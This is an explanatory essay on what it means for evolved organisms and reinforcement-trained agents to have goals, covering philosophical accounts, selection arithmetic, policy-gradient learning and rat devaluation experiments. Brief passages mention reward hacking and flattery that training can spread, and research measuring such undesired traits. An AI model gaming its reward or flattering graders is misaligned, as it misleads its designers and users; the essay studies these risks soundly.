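# Goals in evolved and reinforcement-trained agents, and the risk of unintended targets

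## What it means to say that a learner has a goal

Evolution by natural selection and reinforcement learning both produce capable behaviour that nobody specified in advance. Each process tries out variants, scores them in some way, and keeps what scores well. Natural selection has shaped every living organism. Engineers use reinforcement learning, a family of computer methods, to train game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chatbots. People readily say that the products of both have goals, for example that a swallow flies south to reach a warmer climate or that a chess program tries to win. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have long disagreed about what this means. The disagreement has practical consequences, because a system can earn a high score while pursuing something that nobody meant to encourage.

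Many freshwater plankton change their depth over the course of a day. The philosopher Larry Wright observed in 1973 that experiments with artificial light can reveal the goal of this behaviour, which is to keep the light around the animals roughly constant. But constant light is of little use to plankton in itself. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Samir Okasha says the behaviour most likely evolved because it helped plankton avoid predators (Wright had suggested the oxygen supply). In a tank with a lamp and no predators, the plankton would presumably keep adjusting their depth and gain nothing by it. The light is a *proxy* for safety, which means that the plankton track it instead of safety because the two went together while selection was acting.

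### What selection and reward score

Natural selection requires a population whose members differ, whose offspring resemble them, and whose differences affect how many offspring they leave. Traits that help organisms reproduce then become more common over the generations. Biologists define an organism's *fitness* as its expected contribution of offspring to later generations. Evolutionary computing applies the same process to candidate programs or designs. A computer repeatedly copies the better candidates with small changes, and a candidate's fitness is the score that determines whether the computer copies it.

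In reinforcement learning there is usually one learner, which the field calls an *agent*. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, the *reward*. A learning algorithm uses that number to change how the agent acts later, so that actions with good results become more likely. The rule that turns observations into actions is the *policy*. In current systems it is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. What counts is normally the total reward over time, with later rewards weighing less. If *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1, the algorithm tries to raise the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

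The *selection target* of such a process is whatever it scores, such as offspring for the plankton or points for a network that learns a video game. The selection target need not appear anywhere inside the learner. Plankton have no idea of fitness, and many policies never receive the reward as an input; the reward affects them only because the algorithm uses it to alter their settings. A *goal*, by contrast, is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about, and not by luck. The theories disagree about what else a system needs to have a goal.

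### Organisms as agents

Biologists often write about organisms as though they were making plans, using "goal" to refer to the evolutionary function of a behaviour. For example, they say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to grow up instead. Okasha says that the bee does not want anything, and that its nervous system is too simple for the explanation to be literally true. Biologists who use the word this way are describing the selection target in psychological language, not what goes on in the bee.

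Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* distinguishes two ways of applying the language of agency to evolution. Type 1 treats the products of selection as agents, usually organisms and sometimes genes or groups. Type 2 treats the process of selection as an agent, as when people write of Mother Nature choosing a design. Okasha would give up type 2. Veit's *Agential thinking* (2021) explains that it reinforces a common misconception that selection is a directed process leading to ever-higher fitness and perfectly adapted organisms. Okasha finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that selection maximises fitness. The training process in reinforcement learning is not an agent either, but unlike natural selection it has a designer, who has purposes and chose the reward in the hope that it would serve them.

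Treating an organism as an agent can be sound, but only if the organism has what Okasha calls *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness. Genes that spread at their carrier's expense can violate this condition. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that disrupt sperm production, so that no sperm with a Y chromosome survive. These males produce far fewer viable sperm than normal males, but the trait evolved because it benefits the X chromosome and the genes on it. A biologist who assumed that everything about the fly served the fly's reproduction would not understand why this trait evolved. Parasites can have a similar effect. An ant that harbours a certain liver fluke still forages for its own benefit, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the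 tip, where a sheep is more likely to swallow it. The fluke needs a sheep to complete its life cycle.

Wilson, reviewing *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, argues that conflict among genes is so widespread that hardly any organism would meet a strict version of the unity condition, while a loose version settles less than Okasha hopes. Some flowering plants, for example, carry mitochondrial genes that make them male-sterile, which helps those genes because mitochondria pass through the female line. Okasha assigns the goal of sterility to the genes. Wilson thinks we could instead say that the plant tolerates the sterility, much as people live with conflicting motives. He is right that unity comes in degrees, and Okasha's 2022 paper requires only a close approximation to it. The condition is still useful as a diagnostic. When a behaviour makes no sense as a means to the organism's own reproduction,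 we have reason to look for something else that selection was favouring.

Biologists also disagree about whether this language is useful. Gardner (2019) defends it on practical grounds: people solve many logical problems easily once the problems involve agents with goals, so biologists who think in these terms notice patterns that they would miss in the arithmetic of gene frequencies. Veit sees the same ease as a reason for caution. In a classic experiment from 1944, adults who watched a circle and two triangles move around a screen attributed intentions to the shapes. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne reject a more ambitious thesis, that organisms have a capacity for agency which neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They consider it theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology, but they are not criticizing the heuristic that Gardner defends. Okasha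 (2024), in *The Concept of Agent in Biology*, distinguishes at least four senses of "agent": minimal, intelligent, rational and intentional.

### Four accounts of having a goal

If an organism's goal is defined as whatever its behaviour evolved to do, then what the animal pursues cannot differ from what selection favoured, and the plankton cannot be an example of such a difference. Three other accounts of goals allow the two to differ.

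The standard theory of biological function closes the gap by appealing to history. It holds that a trait is for the effect that led selection to preserve it. In Veit's example, a heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but it is for pumping, because only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Veit contrasts this with the sun, which warms the planets but is not for anything, because nothing put it there to warm them. Fred Dretske and Patrick Butlin have extended the idea from ancestral selection to what an individual learns in its own lifetime. One difficulty is that a behaviour can have a chain of effects. If its first result leads to a second that raises fitness, then both results raise fitness, and Okasha concludes that calling one of them "the" function is partly a matter of convention. Another difficulty is that functions and goals belong to different kinds of thing. For example,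 a stag's antlers have a function, but it makes little sense to ask what their goal is.

**Control.** A second tradition, which grew out of cybernetics in the 1940s, focuses on how behaviour corrects itself. In 1977 the philosopher Ernest Nagel named two marks of a goal-directed system. It can reach its end state by different routes and from different starting points (plasticity), and it makes internal adjustments that compensate for disturbances (persistence). His example was the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent. The typical mechanism is negative feedback, in which the system registers a gap between its present state and the end state and responds in a way that shrinks it. These two marks don't exclude a marble, which comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl from wherever it is released, so Nagel had to add a further and rather obscure requirement.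 Another difficulty is that a salmon may swim towards its home stream after the stream has dried up. The salmon seems to have a goal, but there is no end state for it to reach. Okasha concludes that a system's actual behaviour leaves its goal heavily underdetermined.

**Prediction.** The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed judging the attribution of goals by how much it helps us predict behavior. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he describes three ways to predict the moves of a chess computer one is playing against. From the *physical stance*, one would trace electrical states through the machine, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the *design stance*, one would follow the program's instructions and assume that they run correctly, but the best programs were already too complicated for that in 1971. From the *intentional stance*, one assumes that the machine is rational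 and has suitable information and the goals of chess, then works out the best move. The prediction is the same whether one calls the attributed goals "desires" or "goal specifications".

A decade later, Dennett (1981) made a stronger claim in *True Believers*, that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in many cases is a believer in the fullest sense. He considers the objection that the lectern in his lecture room would then qualify, since it behaves exactly like a rational agent that wants above all to stay where it is. He answers that we already knew the lectern would stay put, so the attribution adds no predictive power. Another objection is that, on this view, goals exist only for observers too slow to do the physics. Dennett replies that even physicists who could calculate every particle's path would miss something real if they saw only particles. For example,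 a stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless different movements of hand and voice, and all of them have the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to use the strategy, but how well it works is an objective fact.

The difficulty here is how the stance starts. Dennett's rule is to attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, and he assumes that natural selection has made living things want roughly what helps them survive and propagate. So the first guess about a creature's goal is its selection target. That guess can also survive evidence that seems to count against it. Plankton that follow a lamp in an empty tank might have constant light as their goal, or they might have safety as their goal and falsely believe that the light is a sign of danger. Dennett stresses that we have to ascribe beliefs and desires together, each in light of the other. To tell which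 explanation is right, one would have to give the plankton a chance to learn that the light is harmless and see whether they stopped following it.

**Representation.** On the remaining account, a system has a goal if some inner state stands for the outcome and helps to produce the behaviour. Okasha describes the simplest arrangement, in which the system compares a state that represents the goal with how things are, and changes things accordingly. This does not require consciousness. The account easily covers the salmon, since an animal can represent a stream that no longer exists. It also explains why behaviour can mislead. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way, which looks like planning, but experiments showed that they steer from moment to moment by a rule about horizontal lines in their field of view. The account's weakness is that it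 is unclear what counts as representing. Sensible people disagree, for example, about whether a tadpole's genes represent the adult frog. Okasha leaves that question open, but finds this account the most promising of those that treat goals as an objective feature of the world.

A thermostat, a cactus spine and a chess program bring out the differences.

| | History | Control | Prediction | Representation |
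|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Only by way of its maker's intention | Yes | Barely | In the simplest sense |
| Cactus spine | Yes: protection from plant-eaters | No | Not for the spine; perhaps for the whole cactus | No |
| Chess program | By way of its programmers or its training | Yes | Yes | Depends on how it works inside |

The thermostat and the spine get nearly opposite verdicts. A thermostat corrects the temperature, but it has no ancestors that survived by doing so, and an engineer can predict it well without mentioning goals. Dennett calls it about as degenerate a case as could hold one's attention. The same mechanism, connected to other parts, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its setting is hardly about temperature in any rich sense. The spine has the right history of selection, but it does nothing, so predicting its behaviour from its desires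 would be like predicting the lectern's. The cactus as a whole is a better candidate, since a biologist who asks what would help it survive may well form useful expectations about where spines should grow.

The chess program does well on control because it switches to another line of attack when an opponent blocks the first, and Dennett devised the intentional stance for programs like this. Whether it also represents winning depends on how it chooses its moves. A program that generates possible lines of play and tests their consequences contains something that stands for winning and uses it to choose. A network could in principle play well by reacting to patterns on the board, without any such representation. The two might make much the same moves, and we could tell them apart only by inspecting the mechanism or by testing the network on kinds of positions it had not been trained on.

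### Goals as rewards

Reinforcement learning usually defines goals mathematically, in terms of reward. The *reward hypothesis*, which Richard Sutton proposed in 2004, holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, called reward. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) credit the hypothesis with much of the field's success but doubt that it holds for every purpose. They rely on a 2023 proof by Michael Bowling and others. Suppose a goal is a ranking of outcomes, and a reward function captures the goal if total reward ranks the outcomes in the same order. An ordinary reward function can capture the goal exactly when the ranking satisfies five axioms. Four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical axioms for rational choice under risk. The fifth, roughly,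 governs how much less an outcome counts when it comes a step later.

They mainly doubt *completeness*, the axiom that of any two outcomes, one is better or the two are equally good. Many philosophers think some values can't be compared this way, and the paper gives the examples of happiness versus justice and a walk on the beach versus breakfast. Reward can't faithfully represent a purpose that leaves such pairs unranked, because given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. The axiom of independence is also a problem because it excludes some risk-sensitive aims.

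Rewards that depend only on the current situation and action, called Markov rewards, have a further limit. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, report a theorem that for some divisions of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, no Markov reward scores every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. For example, an agent moves back and forth between two rooms, presses a red or a blue button in each, and is meant to press the same colour in both. Its total reward is the sum of one part for its choice in the first room and one for its choice in the second. The totals for red-red and blue-blue together equal the totals for red-blue and blue-red together, because both sums contain the same four parts. The two matching policies therefore cannot both score above the two mismatched ones. A designer can fix this by letting the reward depend on the previous button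 too, but there is no such fix for incomparable values.

Abel and Ho also say that researchers in cognitive science and computer science now tend to use "goal" to mean a representation that directs behaviour rationally and combines with other goals and with knowledge of the world. For example, someone who wants to avoid injury, and learns that stretching prevents it, starts to stretch. Neither a thermostat's setting nor a habit can combine with new knowledge in this way. On their analysis, a rewards table is only the written form of a goal. The table's meaning lies in how it ranks policies, so two quite different sets of numbers can express the same goal.

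The reward hypothesis concerns what a designer can express, not what a trained system pursues. A policy shaped by training may, like the plankton, respond to something that merely accompanied the reward, even though textbooks describe the agent as always trying to increase its reward. Watching the policy's actions is not enough to identify its goal either. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point to an old result about inferring rewards from behaviour: any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything, since every action is then equally good. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have that as its goal. They conclude that whether a system has a goal depends on a frame of reference, a set of prior choices about where the system ends and what counts as pursuit, and that these choices are arbitrary.

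"Arbitrary" seems too strong. The argument is philosophical and has no formal proof, as its authors acknowledge, and they suggest that one might choose among frames by how well each predicts and explains. Two descriptions that fit the same past behaviour can disagree about what a system will do when circumstances change, and then what it does will support one of them, whatever frame the observer prefers. Evidence about goals has to come from such changes or from the system's internal mechanism.

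Three questions therefore apply to any evolved or trained learner: what the evolutionary or training process scored, what the learner pursues, and what evidence would distinguish the two.

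## How selection and reward change behaviour

In both natural selection and reinforcement learning, scores change how often something occurs, whether that is a type of organism in a population or an action by a single learner. The arithmetic is largely the same, so one example can illustrate both. In this example, option A scores 1 and option B scores 0.5. A starts at 20 per cent of the total and B at 80 per cent.

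### One generation of selection

Suppose A and B are two strains of bacteria and the scores are their fitnesses, so each A cell leaves one descendant on average and each B cell leaves half of one. Out of 100 cells, the 20 A cells leave 20 descendants and the 80 B cells leave 40. The number of A cells stays the same, but their share rises from 20 per cent to 33 per cent (20 out of 60) because B cells leave fewer descendants on average. In general, a type's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness of the population, which here gives 0.2 × 1 / 0.6. Doubling both fitnesses would not change the new shares.

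In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that covers this case and a great many others. Give each individual a number *z* for some trait and a number *w* for its fitness. From one generation to the next, the average of the trait changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄ + E(*w* Δ*z*) / w̄

A bar and E both mean an average over the population, and Δ*z* is the average difference in the trait between an individual's offspring and the individual itself. Cov is the *covariance*, which is the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of the averages of *w* and *z*. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to be fitter.

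For the bacteria, let *z* be 1 for an A cell and 0 for a B cell, so the average of *z* is A's share. The average of *w* × *z* is 0.2, because only A cells contribute to it. The product of the averages is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the covariance is 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08. Dividing by the average fitness of 0.6 gives 0.133, so A's share rises from 20 to 33 per cent, as before.

The second term of the equation covers transmission, meaning everything that makes offspring differ from their parents. It is zero if A cells always produce A cells. If one in ten of their offspring mutates into B, the term is −0.033 and A reaches only 30 per cent. Coding types as 1 and 0 works well enough when there are two, but not for traits with several unordered values, such as colour or shape. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) derives a version for such traits that tracks the whole distribution of types.

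Price's equation applies however inheritance works, and whether or not the things being copied are alive. Because it is so general, it predicts little by itself. It accounts for one step exactly, but applying it to the next step requires the new covariance.

### The same change in a single learner

Now suppose that A and B are two actions open to one learner, which chooses A with a probability of 0.2. In 1973 the economist John Cross proposed a rule for how such a learner might respond to reward. After each choice, the probability of the chosen action rises by a fraction α*r* of its distance from 1, where *r* is the reward, which lies between 0 and 1, and α is a small number called the *step size*. The probability of the other action falls by the same amount.

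With a step size α of 0.1, choosing A raises its probability from 0.20 to 0.28. Choosing B also earns a reward, which makes B slightly more likely and lowers A's probability to 0.19. The learner chooses B four times as often as A, so A's probability falls on most trials. But each rise is eight times as large as each fall, so A's probability increases by an average of 0.2 × 0.08 − 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 per trial, or 0.08 times the step size.

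If *p* is the probability of A and r̄ is the learner's average reward, the average change is α*p*(*r*<sub>A</sub> − r̄). Without the α, this is the *replicator equation*, which biologists use to describe selection in continuous time. A type's share grows in proportion to its current share and to how far its score exceeds the average. The expression without α is also the covariance from Price's equation, so its value is again 0.08. The change over one generation of selection is this covariance divided by the average fitness, while the average change under Cross's rule is the covariance multiplied by the step size, α.

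The match holds for average behaviour and small learning steps. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin, who proved it in 1997, also pointed out that a single learner can end up in a state the replicator equation would never reach. Early bad luck may push the probability of choosing A so close to zero that the learner hardly ever tries A again and settles permanently on B.

In modern systems, a neural network computes a number for each option, and a formula called *softmax* converts these numbers into probabilities. With numbers *a* and *b* for the two options, the probability of A is e<sup>*a*</sup> / (e<sup>*a*</sup> + e<sup>*b*</sup>). After each action, *policy gradient* methods move the network's settings in the direction that makes that action more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward. On average, the settings move in the direction in which expected reward rises most steeply. In *Reinforcement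 Learning*, a chapter of his book on training language models from human feedback, Lambert explains that policy gradient methods made such training popular. In that training, the action is a whole answer, and a second model often supplies the reward.

If the settings in the example are *a* and *b* themselves and the step size is η, then on average *a* rises by 0.08η and *b* falls by the same amount, so the gap between them widens by 0.16η. Near the starting point, the probability of A rises by *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.16 per unit of gap. The probability therefore rises by 0.16 × 0.16η, or 0.0256η, which is less than a third of what Cross's rule gives for the same step size.

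The shortfall comes from measuring a step by how far it moves the settings. The *natural gradient* instead measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities, using a quantity called the Fisher information. Here it divides the slope of expected reward along the gap, 0.08, by the Fisher information, 0.16. The gap then widens by 0.5η and the probability of A rises by 0.08η, just as under the replicator equation. Biologists had already found the same geometry in selection. Stillwell (2026), in *A finite-population bound on the selection limit*, traces it to work by Akin and Shahshahani, and calculates that in one standard notation a change in gene frequencies is half a natural-gradient step on average fitness.

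| Rule | Change in the share of A | From 20% | From 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generation of selection | *p*(*r*<sub>A</sub> − r̄) / r̄ | 0.133 | 0.0098 |
| Cross's rule, on average | α*p*(*r*<sub>A</sub> − r̄) | 0.08α | 0.005α |
| Softmax policy gradient | 2η*p*²(1 − *p*)²(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>) | 0.0256η | 0.0001η |
| Natural gradient | η*p*(*r*<sub>A</sub> − r̄) | 0.08η | 0.005η |

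Rare options grow slowly under every rule, but by far the slowest is the ordinary policy gradient, which raises A from 1 per cent about fifty times more slowly than the natural gradient does. What a model tends to do before reinforcement learning starts can therefore matter a great deal. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates these "rich-get-richer" effects with a simplified model, as part of the group's case for studying what earlier training has put into a language model.

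In each of the learning rules, reward is a multiplier. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, write a language model's update as the product of the learning rate, a reward signal for the answer it gave, and the direction that would make that answer more likely. The signal usually compares the answer with others to the same question, so a below-average answer gets a negative number and becomes less likely. Reward sets the size and direction of the update even if the model doesn't perceive the reward, which is one reason some researchers deny that a trained agent must be pursuing reward.

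### Traits that nobody scored

Price's equation also applies to traits that do not affect the score. Suppose that A answers are full solutions to a mathematics problem and B answers are partial ones. Three quarters of the A answers and one quarter of the B answers begin by restating the question, which the grader ignores. At the start, 35 per cent of all answers restate the question. After one round of selection the figure is 42 per cent, because the covariance between restating and the score is 0.04, and dividing this by the mean score of 0.6 gives an increase of 0.067. If selection continues until only A answers are left, and copies them faithfully, restating levels off at 75 per cent because it no longer covaries with the score.

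Light-following could spread among plankton through the same kind of association.

The covariance between a trait and a score is their correlation multiplied by the spread of each. A trait that all candidates share equally therefore cannot respond to selection, however useful it is. *Value Dynamics*, a 2026 experiment, applies this arithmetic to language models trained in rounds, with a judge choosing among candidate answers. It found that one can forecast a model's final value from two first-round measurements: how widely the candidate answers vary, and how strongly the judge's choices correlate with that value. A version of the calculation with added noise reproduces the direction and pace of the changes and how much runs differ.

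The simplest hypothesis in *Physics of RL* is that patterns of thinking that correlate with high reward will increase during training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a causal version, in which training favours a pattern to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes the pattern to be selected. Correlation is enough to predict what spreads in a single round. Over many rounds the causal version is the better guide, provided that something keeps breaking up accidental associations. Varied training tasks can do this, and so can sexual reproduction, which reshuffles genes that started out together. Otherwise, a helpful trait and one that merely accompanies it will spread together, and their frequencies can't be used to tell which one helps.

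Much of the debate about which traits training encourages has been qualitative. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* proposed *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a model show a given trait more or less often. Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They checked the framework on several language models and several ways of running reinforcement learning. They are mainly interested in traits that developers do not want, since a developer who knows which pressure made such a trait more common can act on the cause. If graders reward flattery, for example, the grading has to change, but if flattery merely accompanies good answers in the training data, it might be enough to reward some good answers that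 are blunt.

The transmission term is also useful in training. *PRICE-RL* (2026) introduces an algorithm for designing biological sequences. The algorithm splits every update exactly into a selection part, which reweights variants that the policy already produces, and a transmission part, which moves the policy towards new ones. The balance between the two parts is also a warning sign for *reward hacking*, or scoring highly in a way the designer did not intend.

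### Whether selection maximises anything

Selection makes fitter types more common, and in the example average fitness rises from 0.6 to 0.667. It doesn't follow that selection makes populations as fit as possible. People who make that general claim usually cite Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930. A simple form of the theorem follows from Price's equation when the trait *z* is fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its *variance*, a measure of how much individuals differ. Here the variance is 0.04, and dividing it by the initial average fitness of 0.6 gives the rise of 0.067.

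A variance is never negative, so the selection term can never lower average fitness. The transmission term, which covers any change in each type's fitness, can. As Stillwell explains, the modern reading of the theorem, which goes back to Price, treats it as an identity for only the part of the change in average fitness that comes from shifting gene frequencies while each gene's contribution to fitness stays fixed. (In sexual species, the relevant variance is the part that comes from adding up the effects of separate genes.) The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an overall fall in average fitness.

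It does fall in the *prisoner's dilemma*, a standard game about cooperation. Individuals meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each, and two defectors leave 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves 5 and the cooperator none. Offspring behave as their parents did.

Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. Cooperators leave 1.5 offspring on average and defectors leave 3, so the population average is 2.25. After one generation, the share of cooperators has dropped from a half to a third. If each type had kept its old fitness, the average would now be 2.5, and the increase of 0.25 is exactly what Fisher's theorem gives. But there are now fewer cooperators to meet, so fitness falls to 1 for cooperators and 2.33 for defectors, and the population average falls to 1.89. If this continues,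 nearly everyone will be a defector and leave one offspring.

In nature too, an individual's fitness depends on the individuals around it. Wilson describes red fire ants whose workers kill queens that carry a different version of a particular gene, apparently recognising them by smell. The fitness of a queen with a given version therefore depends on which versions the workers around her have. Mutation alone can also lower average fitness. If the bacterial population started with only A cells, and one in ten of their offspring turned into B, the average would fall from 1 and settle at 0.9.

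In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch (2015) examined whether the idea that natural selection maximises fitness could be rescued by the modern reading of Fisher's theorem or by Formal Darwinism, a research programme that links changes in gene frequency to optimal choice. He concluded that neither establishes a maximisation principle of any biological significance. He recommended looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, then showing that those conditions were met when a particular trait evolved. Okasha likewise thinks the assumption that organisms are well adapted should rest on evidence rather than theory.

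Policy gradient training has a stronger guarantee, as long as the task stays the same. A small enough step along the true gradient cannot lower the expected reward, and in the example it raises it by 0.0128η. The policy may still stop at a point where every small change lowers the expected reward but a large one would raise it. The guarantee also no longer holds when the source of the reward changes during training. For example, suppose two learners that use Cross's rule play a prisoner's dilemma against each other, with the payoffs scaled to fit between 0 and 1. Defecting gives each learner a higher payoff whatever the other does, so they tend to drift into mutual defection, where both receive less than they would if both cooperated.

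### Selection as a learning process

Even if selection does not reliably maximise fitness, we can still ask how well it uses the information in fitness differences. In *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) treat the changing make-up of a population as a record of its past environments, and use machine learning tools to measure how efficiently selection builds that record. They start from a 1961 result by the geneticist Motoo Kimura, who found that the information a population gains when one type replaces another is proportional to the growth it misses out on during the replacement.

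In the bacteria example, A takes over completely after many generations. Only a fifth of the population started as A, so a population made up entirely of A from the start would by then be five times as large. A's rise from a one-in-five share to certainty is a gain of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits of information, and the lost growth, measured in doublings, is also about 2.3. This loss is a cost compared with an ideal population that was well adapted from the start. Critics objected to the word "cost" because a population that evolves does better than one that doesn't. McGee and colleagues quote the biologist Joseph Felsenstein's explanation of the cost, which is that selection is "less efficient than divine intervention".

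McGee and colleagues found that Kimura's model did not agree with selection experiments on the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. They replaced his measure with *regret*, a term from learning theory. Regret compares the growth of the evolving lineage with that of a lineage whose composition stays fixed through the same sequence of environments. This separates the loss caused by slow selection from the unavoidable loss that arises because no fixed mixture of types suits every environment in a changing sequence. They proved that the information gained cannot exceed the regret, and their experiments confirmed this bound. It holds however the environment changes, and also when fitness depends on how common each type is, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

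They also show that selection is, in the long run, an optimal method for the basic problem that evolving populations face, and that in complex environments it acquires information more efficiently than comparable processes. An older result makes this less surprising. Erick Chastain and others showed that weak selection on genes that recombine freely works in the same way as *multiplicative weights*, a computer science method in which one keeps a weight for each option, multiplies it by a factor that depends on how well the option did, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

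Selection can be described as learning even if no individual in the population knows anything. It preserves a record of which types did well, but not why. Plankton, for example, carry a record of the light levels their ancestors did well in, but not of the predators that made those levels safer. Similarly, a policy trained by reward may reflect a great deal about which actions scored well and nothing about what the designer wanted those actions to achieve.

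### Where evolution and training differ

Selection acts on the genetic instructions for building a body and a brain, which carry almost nothing of what an animal learns during its life. What the brain learns may not match what selection favoured; human values are a familiar example. Reinforcement learning usually changes the learner directly, so what a network learns in one update persists unless later updates overwrite it.

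A population also contains many variants at once, so a single A cell among millions of B cells can start a takeover, although it may just as well die out by chance. Such chance matters most in small populations. Stillwell calculates a limit on how far a finite population will typically end up below the best combination of genes available to it, and finds that the average shortfall, as a fraction of that best, becomes tiny once selection is clearly stronger than chance at every gene. A single policy has no competing variants. If it always chooses B, it receives a reward of 0.5 each time and never gets the reward that would have taught it to choose A.

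Language model training is somewhat closer to selection in a population, because the model often produces a group of answers to each question and the algorithm compares them. If all the answers in a group score the same, the reward changes nothing. Variety can also run out over time. Huang and colleagues trained models from two families on problems with checkable answers, using five common recipes, and found that accuracy often dropped abruptly after a long period of improvement. They prove that, under conditions typical of such training, the model tends to put nearly all its probability for a given question on one way of solving it, although good accuracy across questions needs several. To maintain variety, as mutation does in a living population, they prompted the model to try different methods and kept any one from dominating, which improved scores by up to 13.4 percentage points.

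Mutations arise regardless of whether they would help. A gradient update, by contrast, adjusts each setting in the network in the direction that makes the answer the model gave more or less likely. Different answers depend on many of the same settings, so an update on one answer also affects others. Huang and colleagues sorted correct solutions to mathematics problems by method and calculated how strongly an update on one solution would affect another. Making one solution more likely mostly did the same for solutions that used the same method, but it had little effect on those that used different methods or made them less likely.

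Training can make a neural network more likely to give a kind of answer that it never produced in training and that no grader ever saw, because that kind of answer shares parameters with answers that scored well. Nothing quite like this happens among bacteria, where one cell's success does not make its neighbours more like it. Each update strengthens whatever in the network led to the rewarded answer, which may be a fixed reaction to some feature of the question or a plan aimed at a result. If both lead to the same answer, they earn the same reward.

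## The rat at the lever: telling a goal from a habit

A hungry rat that gets a food pellet for pressing a lever will soon press it often. The rat may want the pellet and know that pressing produces one. Or it may press out of habit, because earlier pellets have trained it to press at the sight of the lever. The pressing looks the same in both cases and earns the same food. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, psychologists at Cambridge, published an experiment that could tell the two explanations apart.

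### The law of effect

The idea that reward builds fixed reactions goes back to Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist who shut cats in "puzzle boxes" in the 1890s. A cat could get out and reach food by an action such as clawing at a loop of string. At first it scratched and bit at everything until it happened to make the right movement. With repetition its escape time fell, for example from 300 seconds to 6 or 7.

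Thorndike explained this with the *law of effect*. Appalachian State University's *Thorndike's Law of Effect* reproduces his 1911 wording. Under this law, a response closely followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected with the situation, so it is more likely when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection, and stronger satisfaction or discomfort has a larger effect. Cross's learning rule works much the same way but has only one situation.

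On this account, the food strengthens the bond between situation and response but is not part of that bond. A cat that learned only this way would not expect anything when it clawed the string, even though food was the selection target.

### Spoiling the reward

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. Some rats worked for sugar pellets and got grain pellets free, and others did the reverse. The experimenters then removed the lever and made one food unattractive by letting the rats eat it and injecting them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. After three such sessions, the rats refused that food. Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*. The devalued food was the one the rats had worked for in the experimental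 group, and the free one in the control group.

Finally the lever came back, but pressing it no longer produced food. If it had, even a rat that didn't know what the lever did could have pressed it, tasted a disgusting pellet and pressed less from then on, as the law of effect predicts. Without pellets, the rat could rely only on what it had learned earlier. It had never felt sick after a press, because there was no lever in the chamber when it fell ill.

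In both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments, the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control rats. The law of effect doesn't explain this difference, because pressing had brought both groups the same rewards. Further tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

*A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes the two parts of Dickinson's definition of goal-directed action as a belief that the action causes the outcome and a desire for that outcome. A rat that had come to dislike the pellets but did not know that pressing the lever produced them would keep pressing. A rat that knew this but could not take its new dislike into account would also keep pressing. This definition is close to the representation account of goals, but it comes with an experiment that can show when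 an animal does not meet it.

### How actions become habits

*Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) summarises a follow-up study in which Adams rewarded some rats for 100 lever presses and others for 500 before spoiling the food. The rats with 100 rewarded presses then pressed less, while those with 500 pressed just as much as rats whose food was still good. Psychologists call this second kind of behaviour a *habit*. Here more reward made the rats less responsive to the value of the food, so a long history of reward is not in itself evidence that a learner is pursuing the reward.

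The way the food arrives also matters. Several earlier devaluation experiments with rats had failed, and all of them used an *interval schedule*, on which a pellet becomes available only after some time has passed and the next press collects it. Adams and Dickinson used a *ratio schedule*, on which every press has the same chance of producing a pellet. Suppose a rat speeds up from 10 presses a minute to 20. If one press in ten produces a pellet on average, the rat gets 2 pellets a minute instead of 1. If instead a pellet becomes available about a minute after the last one was collected, and the rat presses at random moments, its rate rises only from about 0.91 pellets a minute to 0.95.

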